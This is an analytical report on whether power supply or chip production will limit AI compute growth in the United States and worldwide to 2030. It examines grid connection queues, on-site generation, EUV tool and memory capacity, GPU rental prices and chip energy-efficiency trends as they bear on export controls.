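The forecasts differ partly because some are for average power use and others for capacity. Experts told Epoch AI that data centers use 40% to 50% of their rated capacity on average. At 50%, the IEA's forecast of 108 GW of average use worldwide in 2030 would require about 217 GW of capacity. Even so, if the additions in the SemiAnalysis model grow evenly, the United States alone would add about 236 GW in five years, more than the IEA's implied total for the whole world in 2030.

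IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total American electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, adding roughly 10 GW of average demand each year. If the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects for 2026 ran at half capacity, it would account for all of that year's growth.

The 2026 figure is more reliable than the 2030 one because the buildings are already visible in satellite images. Later additions depend on lenders, and Goldman expects debt to pay for about 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027, according to Mills. Even projects under construction can come online in stages. OpenAI planned to have 1.2 GW at its site in Abilene, Texas, by 2026, but Epoch AI found 0.3 GW operating there in April.

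### Two queues for the same grid

Grid operators keep one queue for power plants and batteries waiting to connect, and a separate one for large users of electricity. The 2,600 GW figure that Goldman cites is for power plants and storage. It is more than twice the capacity now installed in the United States, and it measures potential supply rather than demand from data centers.

Most of those plants will never be built. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they made since 2000, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). For plants that were built, the median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Much of the delay is self-reinforcing. A grid operator studies each request on the assumption that earlier projects, and the grid upgrades they pay for, will go ahead. When an earlier developer drops out, the operator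 may have to redo the later studies. In an extreme case, a new study raised one wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running. Because developers can't predict the cost or the wait, they file extra requests to find the cheapest option, which makes the queue longer.

A signed agreement doesn't guarantee a plant either. In PJM, the grid operator for a region from New Jersey to Chicago, about 57 GW of projects have cleared their studies and have signed or been offered agreements. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that since 2020 developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing, mostly because they lacked permits, equipment or finance. Permits caused 29% of the schedule changes in PJM between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains 23%.

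In October 2025, data centers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of demand to ERCOT, which runs the grid for 90% of Texas's electricity. ERCOT's record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. Many of the requests are speculative or duplicates. If data center developers withdrew theirs as often as power plant developers have, about 40 GW would remain, still nearly half the record. Works in Progress also reports that ERCOT expects to be short of power in the summer of 2028.

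ERCOT's board changed the terms for connecting to the Texas grid in June 2026. Under a process called Batch Zero, each large user gets a maximum withdrawal limit, which is the most power it may take from the grid regardless of how much it generates itself. A site that needs 1,000 megawatts could connect with a limit of 100 and generate the rest. A 150-megawatt user can also connect at full size without its own generators if it lets ERCOT cut its draw to 100 megawatts when lines are overloaded. That condition lasts until the grid has been reinforced. Connected sites in Texas may therefore soon have very different rights to electricity, and the number of approvals will be a poor measure of how much computing they can run.

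Elsewhere, users mostly wait to be connected. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a customer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without penalty. According to Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*, the IEA estimated in a 2025 report that new connections take four to eight years in the United States and parts of Europe, and that up to 20% of planned data centers worldwide could face delays.

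### Reliable capacity, equipment and labor

American construction figures overstate the dependable power that solar farms and batteries add. Developers plan to add over 20 GW of each per year, but grid operators have to plan for the hours when supply is tightest, often just after sunset, so they credit each plant only with the power they can count on in those hours. More solar farms add little then, since they all stop generating at about the same time. Four-hour batteries help with shortages of up to four hours, but once a grid has enough of them, more do little for longer shortages.

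By this count, the SemiAnalysis model projects that the United States will add about 15 GW of reliable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Homes, factories and data centers all have to share that capacity. In the model, reliable supply falls below peak demand plus required reserves in 2027. PJM's auction for 2027/2028 already fell about 6.5 GW short of its requirement. It secured about 134.5 GW, for a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%.

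Gas plants could fill the gap, but few will come online soon. The same model shows less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. Buyers now wait three to four years for gas turbines and for the large transformers that connect a plant to the grid, up from about 18 months. As a result, a gas plant that once took two years to develop now takes at least four. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, which should lead manufacturers to expand but lengthens the wait until they do.

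Workers may be as hard to find as turbines. In the interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that about 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW site in Abilene at its peak. At that rate, building 84 GW in a year would take 350,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agreed that labor was a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to get around it by having factories, mainly in Asia, assemble whole rows of servers with their cooling and power equipment. American sites would then need fewer electricians and more imports.

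### How much power will data centers generate themselves?

Elon Musk's company xAI showed how quickly a data center can get power by generating it on site. When its Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

Forecasters disagree widely about how many more data centers will use on-site power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect such plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028, and the market for the equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas in total by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite tracking in early 2026 showed that only about a fifth of planned projects had started clearing land or building.

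Some of this difference comes from comparing equipment capacity with usable power. A site without grid backup needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load, and the IEA calculates that it must build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. At that ratio, 50 GW of equipment would serve 29 to 38 GW of data centers. Even after this adjustment, SemiAnalysis expects more in one year than the IEA expects by the end of the decade.

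The IEA's evidence is strongest for 2026 and 2027, because plants due in those years should already be visible from above. It is weaker for 2029, because construction may not have started yet on plants that take a year or two to build. SemiAnalysis relies on orders and manufacturing capacity, and argues that getting past the turbine shortage was "far easier than many had feared" because smaller makers of engines and fuel cells stepped in. But orders can overstate demand when customers fear a shortage, and SemiAnalysis's forecast for on-site power is based on the highest demand forecast in the field. If AI companies keep expanding at their 2026 pace, on-site power will probably exceed the IEA's range by 2030. The market would reach 50 GW a year only if the rest of the SemiAnalysis forecast also came true.

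Lower reliability standards make on-site power easier. Operators traditionally aimed to keep data centers available 99.999% of the time. Meta now aims for 99% at many of its own AI data centers, which allows almost 88 hours of downtime a year, and omits backup generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt. That target is consistent with Newkirk and colleagues' model, in which paying for more than 99% brought no gain. Meta is designing its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid.

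### Can money end the shortage?

Jason Tofsky, who heads investment banking for digital infrastructure at Goldman Sachs, calls power "probably the forever bottleneck." As Mills relates the argument, AI companies can order chips and put up buildings much faster than the country can build power plants and lines, and local opposition has added to the delays. Goldman arranges financing for digital infrastructure, so it has some interest in people believing the shortage will last. Still, the five-year wait for new power plants supports the concern.

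A Works in Progress article argues that America has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time, because operators build the grid for a few hours of extreme demand. The article recommends auctioning faster places in the connection queue and letting plants connect early, as ERCOT already does, if they agree to shut down when lines are full, but it acknowledges that these reforms would be too slow for an AI race. It also reports shortages of peak capacity in PJM and ERCOT, which qualifies its claim that America has enough electricity. AI makes the peak harder to avoid because training resembles "an always-on industrial process," according to CSIS.

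"Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" (Ho, Edelman, You and Denain, Epoch newsletter, December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up. Generation and demand have both been flat for decades, so the record doesn't show that America can't build more, and companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power.

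Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that doubling the price of electricity would raise this to about $1.50. His estimate is consistent with Newkirk and colleagues' figure of 1.31 kilowatts per chip, at which a ten-cent rise in the hourly cost implies an original electricity price of 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, within the range of American grid prices. A rental price of $2.40 an hour easily covers the increase.

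Patel makes the same argument about the cost of building power plants. The most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and a buyer could pay $3,500 for something less efficient. Spread over five years of continuous use, the extra $2,000 comes to about six cents per H100-hour, before interest. If the site also has to build 50% more capacity than it uses, which is in the middle of the IEA's range, the extra cost rises to about 11 cents, still small next to the value of the chip's output.

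Buyers can afford expensive power, but they also have to find someone to sell it. According to Patel, only three companies make the most efficient large turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 suppliers of gas generation of all kinds, including makers of ship engines, converted aircraft engines and fuel cells. Solar farms with batteries are another source of power. Patel expects each type to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and all of them together to supply hundreds.

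The two sides agree about the grid more than their slogans suggest. Patel's own firm expects American grids to run out of spare capacity by 2027. They disagree about how much power data centers can get without the grid, and the best evidence against Patel on this point is the IEA's count of projects that have barely started. Tofsky's "forever" is also hard to defend, because buyers who can pay several times the usual price for electricity give suppliers a strong reason to expand, and nothing in the forecasts suggests that engines, fuel cells or solar panels can't be made in larger numbers.

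### Flexible data centers and split training runs

Data centers could also connect to the existing grid if they used less power when demand peaks. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand, the figure Ostrovsky cites, if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those times.

A 0.25% cut equals about 22 hours a year at zero power, or 44 hours at half power. A 1 GW site full of H100s, at $2.40 per chip-hour, would lose about $40 million of its $16 billion annual revenue. Waiting an extra year for a connection would cost it the full $16 billion if the chips were already there, so almost any developer should accept the cut in order to connect a year sooner.

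Few data centers have made their power use flexible, and Ostrovsky remarks that they would already be doing so if it were easy. Grid operators need to be able to cut the load automatically, and a cloud company has to explain the interruption to customers who paid for continuous service. PJM wants to include such cuts in its ordinary market so that it doesn't have to request them by hand in an emergency. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption. A national total also doesn't show whether the lines at a particular site can carry the load. ERCOT's option for users who accept cuts is an early test of flexibility.

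Dylan Patel mentions a larger figure of 200 GW, or 20% of a grid of about one terawatt. Unlike the Duke figure, this would require building batteries or rarely used gas plants to cover peak demand. Patel acknowledges that the regulations would be difficult.

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the simplest method. Each training step uses a large batch of data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. Each data center can process part of the batch, and the sites then combine their results to update the model. Epoch gave the example of a 10 GW run split among about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, averaging less than 1 GW per site.

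Splitting a training run across sites takes money and engineering time, and Epoch expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try splitting runs at that scale. Developers have already synchronized data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. Serving customers is easier to spread across sites, because separate copies of a model can answer separate requests. A government that capped the power of each site would therefore make the largest training runs more expensive without setting a firm limit on their size.

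### Epoch's 2024 forecast, two years later

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the tightest limit on AI training by 2030, followed by chips. Chip production would allow a training run of about 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, but Epoch expected only about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> to be feasible overall.

Epoch started with about 40 GW of American data center capacity and assumed it would grow by 15% a year, in line with what utilities and analysts then expected. That gave 90 GW in 2030, of which other computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch guessed that the largest company would hold a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW spread over several sites. Its estimates for such a run ranged from 2 to 45 GW. For a single campus, it expected 1 to 5 GW.

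The campus forecast is on track. Meta should open the first phase of a new data center by early 2028 with 1.7 GW, about as much as Seattle uses at its peak. But the national forecast was far too low. American AI capacity was roughly 21 GW at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis counts about 20 GW of new data centers in 2026, so the total has probably already passed the 30 GW that Epoch expected in 2030. Epoch had warned that its figure was "arguably conservative" because it used utilities' planned growth as a guide to what was possible. Utilities were planning for ordinary customers, but AI companies were willing to pay far more and bring their own turbines.

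Meanwhile, complaints about chips became more common than complaints about power. In March 2026, Dylan Patel called chips the biggest bottleneck and expected chipmakers to produce enough for about 200 GW a year by the end of the decade. But Epoch's ranking was for 2030, so it could still prove right. The expansion since 2024 used up spare grid capacity that had built up over decades of flat demand, and the next 20 GW will be harder to connect than the last.

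If American companies end up with large numbers of chips they can't power, 2027 and 2028 are the most likely years. SemiAnalysis estimates that spare grid capacity will run out in 2027. Few new gas plants will open before 2028, and a large transformer ordered in late 2026 may not arrive until 2029 or 2030. Until then, most of the relief has to come from on-site generators and from data centers that agree to switch off when demand peaks.

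## Chip supply forecasts and market prices: which limit is reached first

A shortage of American grid capacity in 2027 would weaken chip controls only if chips kept arriving faster than companies could power them. Chipmakers also face shortages, which take longer to fix. Dylan Patel points out that a data center takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built some in eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years.

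### What limits the number of chips

TSMC has historically expanded its capacity by less than 10% a year, but it now has nearly 20 factories under construction. Three new plants for its 3-nanometer process, which the next Nvidia chips need, should start production in Taiwan in early 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC has since added a fourth, in Taiwan, for the first half of 2028. These dates come from its October 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Chinese in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, so building more 3-nanometer plants is a sign of how far it underestimated demand.

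Memory supply is even tighter. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, but a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits as HBM as it does as plain DRAM. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so when prices recovered they had no clean-room space for new tools. Patel does not expect significant new space until late 2027 or 2028.

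AI companies can't simply switch from HBM to ordinary memory, because the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary memory using the same length of the chip's edge moves 64 to 128 gigabytes. But AI companies can outbid everyone else for memory. In March 2026, Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, mostly because cheap phones would become too expensive to make.

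Packaging chips is simpler than making processors or memory, so companies can expand packaging capacity faster. Packaging can still run short when the rest of chip production grows. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (June 2026) reported that packaging and memory bottlenecks were affecting cloud prices and access to GPUs.

The last input is the EUV tool, which costs $300 million to $400 million and depends on more than 10,000 suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors can tolerate almost no defects. ASML builds each tool in the Netherlands, disassembles it, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Patel thinks EUV tools will become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers have finished enough buildings to hold them.

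### How many gigawatts can the EUV tools support?

Patel calculates that one gigawatt of Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, so those wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The 5-nanometer and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five passes for each DRAM wafer.

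A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per tool per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000

tools per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel estimates, rounding up, that making enough chips for 1 GW a year takes 3.5 EUV tools. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these tools. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade, for a total of about 700 in 2030. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that is enough to make chips for 200 GW a year.

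That figure assumes that every tool is used for AI chips, which Patel says won't happen. Chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers need the same tools. If AI got half of them, the limit would be 100 GW. The figure also includes tools that arrive too late in 2030 to make any chips that year. With only the tools in place at the end of 2029, about 600, the limit is around 170 GW even if AI gets them all.

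The 200 GW also refers to IT power. Patel would add 20% to 30% for cooling and other losses, so the power supply would have to grow by 240 to 260 GW a year to run that many chips.

The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on how much power each chip draws. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimeter of silicon, and Patel suggests that doubling this might produce 20% more performance. That would be worthwhile when chips are scarce but very wasteful when power is, so a long chip shortage could help bring on a power shortage by encouraging higher power use per chip.

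Other estimates are higher. ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Output would then be about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, reaching Patel's end-of-decade rate two years early. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that by October ASML was looking for ways to exceed this in 2028. But the effect on the 2030 total is modest because most of the tools in use that year will be older. If output stayed at 110 a year after 2028, chipmakers would have about 755 tools in 2030, enough for 216 GW.

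The speed of the tools matters more than their number. Live in the Future, a little-known website, puts the average tool at about 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year. That is 1.4 million passes a year, well over twice Patel's figure, and would raise the limit from 200 GW to 490 GW. Part of the gap probably arises because ASML rates its machines at a set dose of light, and layers that need more light take longer. Its latest model is rated at 230 wafers an hour. Patel's 75 an hour looks closer to factory conditions, though he left out future improvements in speed. ASML sells upgrades for tools already in use, and its service and upgrade business brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

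If half the tools go to AI, these two speeds give a range of 100 to 245 GW a year in 2030. The top of that range depends on a weak source, so I put more weight on the lower half.

The same arithmetic suggests that EUV tools are not the limit yet. The United States is adding about 20 GW in 2026 and has roughly 70% of AI data centers, so the world may be adding about 30 GW. Making the chips for that takes around 100 tools, less than 40% of those installed.

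Memory is closer to its limit. The blogger upcurious estimates in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* that AI will use 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. If 20% supports about 30 GW, 200 GW would take a third more DRAM wafers than the whole industry makes now. Denser memory would reduce that number, but memory makers would still have to add a lot of capacity before EUV tools could become the main limit.

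### The shortages from 2023 to 2026

Chip packaging was the first serious shortage of the AI boom. In September 2023, TSMC chairman Mark Liu said the company needed about 18 months to catch up with demand. TSMC expanded packaging quickly, and attention moved to electricity and to finished buildings with power.

That second shortage was most visible in late 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that autumn that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft would remain short of capacity until at least June 2026.

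Google had the opposite problem at about the same time. It had room in its data centers but not enough of its own TPUs, so it filled the space with Nvidia GPUs. By Patel's account, Google had agreed to sell a million TPUs to Anthropic before it saw how fast its own demand was growing. When it asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Patel says he pieced this story together from supply chain data.

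By early 2026 the main complaint was a shortage of memory and wafers. The price of a gigabyte of DRAM had roughly tripled in a year, to about $12. The shortage has lasted most of a year, and the factories that could end it won't open until late 2027 at the earliest. It is also harder to relieve than earlier shortages. Chipmakers used to find capacity for AI by diverting it from phones and PCs, but Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and there is less capacity left to divert.

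### Why rental prices don't settle the question

By March 2026 some AI companies had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at $2.40 an hour, about $1 more than the chips cost to own and run. This shows that computing is scarce, but not whether chips are the scarce part, because the price of a rented GPU also covers a building, a network and electricity.

That extra dollar per H100-hour tends to go to whoever controls the scarce part, either the chipmaker through higher chip prices or the landlord of the powered building through higher rent. Each H100 takes 1.31 kilowatts, so a landlord who captured the whole dollar could charge about $560 more per kilowatt each month.

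Companies were committing to keep H100s running for years, which suggests they couldn't get enough new chips in March. Patel calculates that if the supply of Nvidia's newest chips were unlimited, competition from Blackwell would push the H100's rental price down to about $1 an hour, and Rubin would push it to 70 cents. A company with plenty of Blackwells but no spare power would also be replacing its H100s with them. However, some companies may have kept their H100s because their data centers couldn't house Blackwells. A Blackwell rack can draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, and many older data centers would need rebuilding to power and cool it.

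Four other signs separate the two shortages better:

| Sign | If chips are scarcer | If power is scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugged inventory | Chips go to work soon after delivery | Buyers store chips or postpone deliveries |
| Resale price of bare chips | Old chips hold their value | Old chips lose value as owners swap them for efficient ones |
| Rent for powered space | Stays near the cost of providing it | Rises far above cost |
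| Delivery times | Buildings wait for chips | Chips wait for grid connections or generators |

### What the signs show in late 2026

A stock of unplugged chips is the clearest warning of a power shortage. In Bryant's October column, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026), Morgan Stanley's analysts say that companies are making more chips than there are places to put them. The analysts expect American data center developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need.

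AI companies also hold almost $350 billion of assets that are not yet in service, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. This total can include unfinished buildings and equipment awaiting installation, and it would rise in any construction boom, so it does not by itself show that GPUs are sitting idle. TSMC's own inventory fell by five days' worth in the third quarter, to 82 days, as the company shipped more wafers.

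A power shortage may never produce much visible chip inventory, because buyers can put off their orders. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, so it can delay the purchase if the building is late.

Resale prices would be the clearest test of whether chips or power is scarcer, since a chip sold on its own comes without power. But they are hard to track because owners mostly sell used AI servers privately. BloombergNEF, a research firm that Bryant cites, suggests that operators could remove older chips from existing data centers to make room for Nvidia's latest. If many did so, used H100s would become cheap even while those still installed rented for high prices. Bryant presents such replacement as an option, not as something operators are already doing on a large scale.

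Indirect evidence suggests that powered space is scarce. Top electricians earn $750,000, and Caterpillar and Bloom Energy have growing backlogs of orders for on-site generators. SpaceX charges very high prices for computing capacity, but those prices include the chips, so, like any GPU rental price, they don't isolate the price of powered space.

Nvidia has offered a $105 billion guarantee of OpenAI's lease payments to help SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, build data centers. In its latest financial report, Nvidia also warns that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt sales. A chip company has little reason to guarantee a customer's rent when it can sell every chip to buyers with data centers ready. The guarantee may also reflect doubts about OpenAI's credit, though, so it does not prove that power is the limit.

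Chipmaking tools and power equipment both have long delivery times. ASML's planned output of chipmaking tools will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026), and some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A gas turbine or large transformer also takes three to four years to arrive. A developer choosing a new American site today will often wait longest for power, but the longest wait in expanding the world's total chip supply for 2028 is for chipmaking tools and the factories to hold them.

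TSMC disagrees with Morgan Stanley. It sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centers, and told investors on October 15 that the results were good. Even after allowing for limits on power and customers' finances, it found that demand for chips exceeded supply, and it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). But its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

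TSMC and Morgan Stanley can both be right for a while, because TSMC is describing orders it has and sites its teams have visited, while Morgan Stanley is adding up everything due by the end of 2028. TSMC also had a reason to sound confident, because shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and other Asian technology companies were falling sharply on the day of the call.

### The fall in AI shares

According to 박, investors were selling because of calls to slow AI development, doubts about returns and financing, and fear that rising interest rates would make it harder to raise money. Even so, TSMC kept its plan to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and ASML had raised the lower end of its sales forecast a day earlier. Both companies plan around orders placed well in advance, so a cut in data center spending would take time to reach them.

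A severe credit squeeze could reduce demand for both chips and power, making both less scarce than forecasters expect. A moderate one could instead leave the United States with more chips than it can power, because expensive credit might reduce the supply of powered data centers first. First-time developers are responsible for almost half of planned American data center capacity, and lenders were already becoming choosier in October. Half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground. TSMC's factories, by contrast, are already under construction and will probably open whether or not those developers get financing.

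### When each limit is likely to bind

Several other forecasters expect power to replace chips as the bottleneck. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, said in September that the bottleneck was moving next to power and the grid, according to 新浪网's *集邦咨询：AI基建瓶颈正从“缺芯”转向“缺电”* (2026). Amir (2026) reports in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* that Gartner, another research firm, thinks access to power may be the limit by 2030. In response to the cancellation of a large data center project in Virginia, Hsiao (2026) argues in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips.

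| Forecast | Scarcer input | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, October 2026 | Chips | Worldwide | Through 2027 |
| ASML, October 2026 | Chipmaking tools | Worldwide | 2027 and 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley, in Bryant | Power | United States | Through 2028 |
| Gartner, in Amir | Power | Not specified | By 2030 |
| Patel, March 2026 | Chips, then EUV tools | Worldwide | To 2030, perhaps to 2035 |

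In the United States, power could become the tighter limit between 2027 and 2030, most likely in 2027 or 2028. Around then, spare grid capacity runs out and new 3-nanometer chip plants open, while few new gas power plants are ready. The shortage could ease in 2029 if on-site generation grows as quickly as SemiAnalysis expects, and EUV tools might then become the limit. If on-site generation grows more slowly, Gartner's date of 2030 would look late.

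Worldwide, chips will probably remain scarcer than power until at least 2029, since chips that can't be powered in the United States can be installed elsewhere. If American companies would otherwise take 70% of new AI chips but can power only two thirds of them, about 23% of the world's output would have to go to other countries, which would then have to install nearly 80% more chips than planned. Patel names Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India as places where data centers are being built quickly. If other countries couldn't install that many chips, power would become the limit worldwide as early as 2028.

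The United States now requires licenses to export advanced chips to two of those four countries, Malaysia and Indonesia. If an American power shortage occurred, licensing officials would therefore have the new task of deciding which foreign data centers get the chips that American ones can't use.

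## Efficiency trends in chips and algorithms

A gigawatt supports more AI work each year, because new chips do more computing per watt and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Both trends affect how long a limit on chips or power can remain effective.

### How fast chips improve per watt

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the usual figure, that leading AI chips had doubled their work per watt every two years in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic AI models use. The fastest chip isn't always the most efficient. Nvidia's H100 did 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, while Meta's much smaller MTIA did up to 2.1 trillion.

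Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found faster improvement. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

Y = αe<sup>βt</sup>

Here Y is the measure and t is the year. The annual growth rate is e<sup>β</sup> − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For the best-performing chip of each year, they got these results:

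| Measure | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 68.7% | 1.32 years |
| Rated power | 8.6% | 8.45 years |
| 16-bit performance per watt | 55.4% | 1.57 years |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | 19.4% | 3.92 years |

The two rates for performance per watt differ partly because Epoch covers about 170 devices from several makers and tracks matrix units separately from a chip's ordinary arithmetic units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine both kinds of unit in one series. Nvidia added native 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, and together these raised performance roughly tenfold. Chips can make that jump only once, so a curve that includes it probably rises faster than efficiency will over the next few years.

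Even 40% a year looks high for recent chips if numerical precision stays the same. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 1,100 watts, or 4.1 trillion per watt. The H200, which has the same processor design as the 2022 H100, does 2.8 trillion per watt. The gain is 45% in three years, or 13% a year. With 4-bit numbers, however, the B300 does 14,000 trillion operations per second, 4.5 times as many per watt as the H200 does at 8 bits. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from less precise arithmetic, which can't continue indefinitely. Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same criticism of "Huang's law," whose figure of 138% annual growth comes from comparing a 16-bit result from 2016 with a 4-bit result from 2024.

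Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to useful work, because chips can hold it only briefly before they overheat, and memory often limits how fast they answer users. But software can improve faster than hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 77% more agent work. Given evidence on both sides, 40% a year is a reasonable middle estimate.

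### How much power reaches the chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPUs receive only about 40% of the power that an AI data center draws at full load. For each watt used by a GPU, the whole facility needs:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts

The first factor covers the rest of the server, such as its CPUs and internal connections. Network switches and management machines add 14%, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses add another 40%. Epoch took the first two factors from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems, so real sites will vary.

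The 1.4 is a PUE for peak load. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), the latest count from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, puts the annual average for AI facilities at only 1.145 in 2024. A site short of power has to fit its peak within its grid connection, so the higher figure is the safer one to use for chip policy.

Better cooling can't add much more. Eliminating all the power lost to cooling and conversion would let an operator run 40% more chips, a one-time gain about equal to one year of chip progress. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI companies start out in modern data centers, so they already have the large savings that came from leaving old server rooms.

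### Replacing chips when power is fixed

At 40% a year, chips improve by a factor of 1.4<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7, in three years. A site that can't get more power but replaces all its chips after three years can therefore run 2.7 times as much compute. Each chip it removes does about 36% as much work per watt as its replacement. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Annual improvement | Source of the rate | Compute from the same power after three years | Old chip's work per watt, compared with a new one |
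|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | H200 to B300, 8-bit | 1.4 times | 69% |
| 19.4% | Memory bandwidth, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.7 times | 59% |
| 40% | Epoch AI | 2.7 times | 36% |
| 55.4% | 16-bit performance, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 3.8 times | 27% |

These gains depend on the rest of the equipment improving as fast as the GPUs. If CPUs and network switches needed as much power per unit of compute as before, the 2.7-fold gain would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

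A site short of power has good reason to retire chips early. Suppose it replaces an equal share of its chips each year and new chips' performance per watt improves by 40% a year. If it keeps each chip for five years, its average chip does 57% as much computing per watt as the newest. If it keeps each chip for three years, the average rises to 74%, and the site gets 30% more compute from the same electricity but has to buy two thirds more chips each year.

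A power shortage still leaves a lot of demand for chips, because an operator whose data center has no spare power may want to replace between a fifth and a third of its chips every year. If a government cut that operator off from new generations of chips, its compute would stop growing, while an unrestricted rival with the same power would gain 40% a year.

There is little evidence yet that operators are retiring chips early. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average, and test four years as an alternative. Some industry experts reported early failures and server lifetimes of one to three years, but other AI servers have run for more than five.

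### Quality denial and used chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing H200 sales to China cut the total processing performance (TPP) advantage of the best American chip, the B300, over the best chip Nvidia could export there from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The B300 draws more power than the H200, so its advantage per watt is only 2.25 times, or 1.45 times at 8-bit precision.

A power-limited buyer that must use H200s instead of B300s loses 31% to 56% of the compute it could have had. If the H200 remains the best chip the buyer can get while newer chips keep improving, the loss will grow every year.

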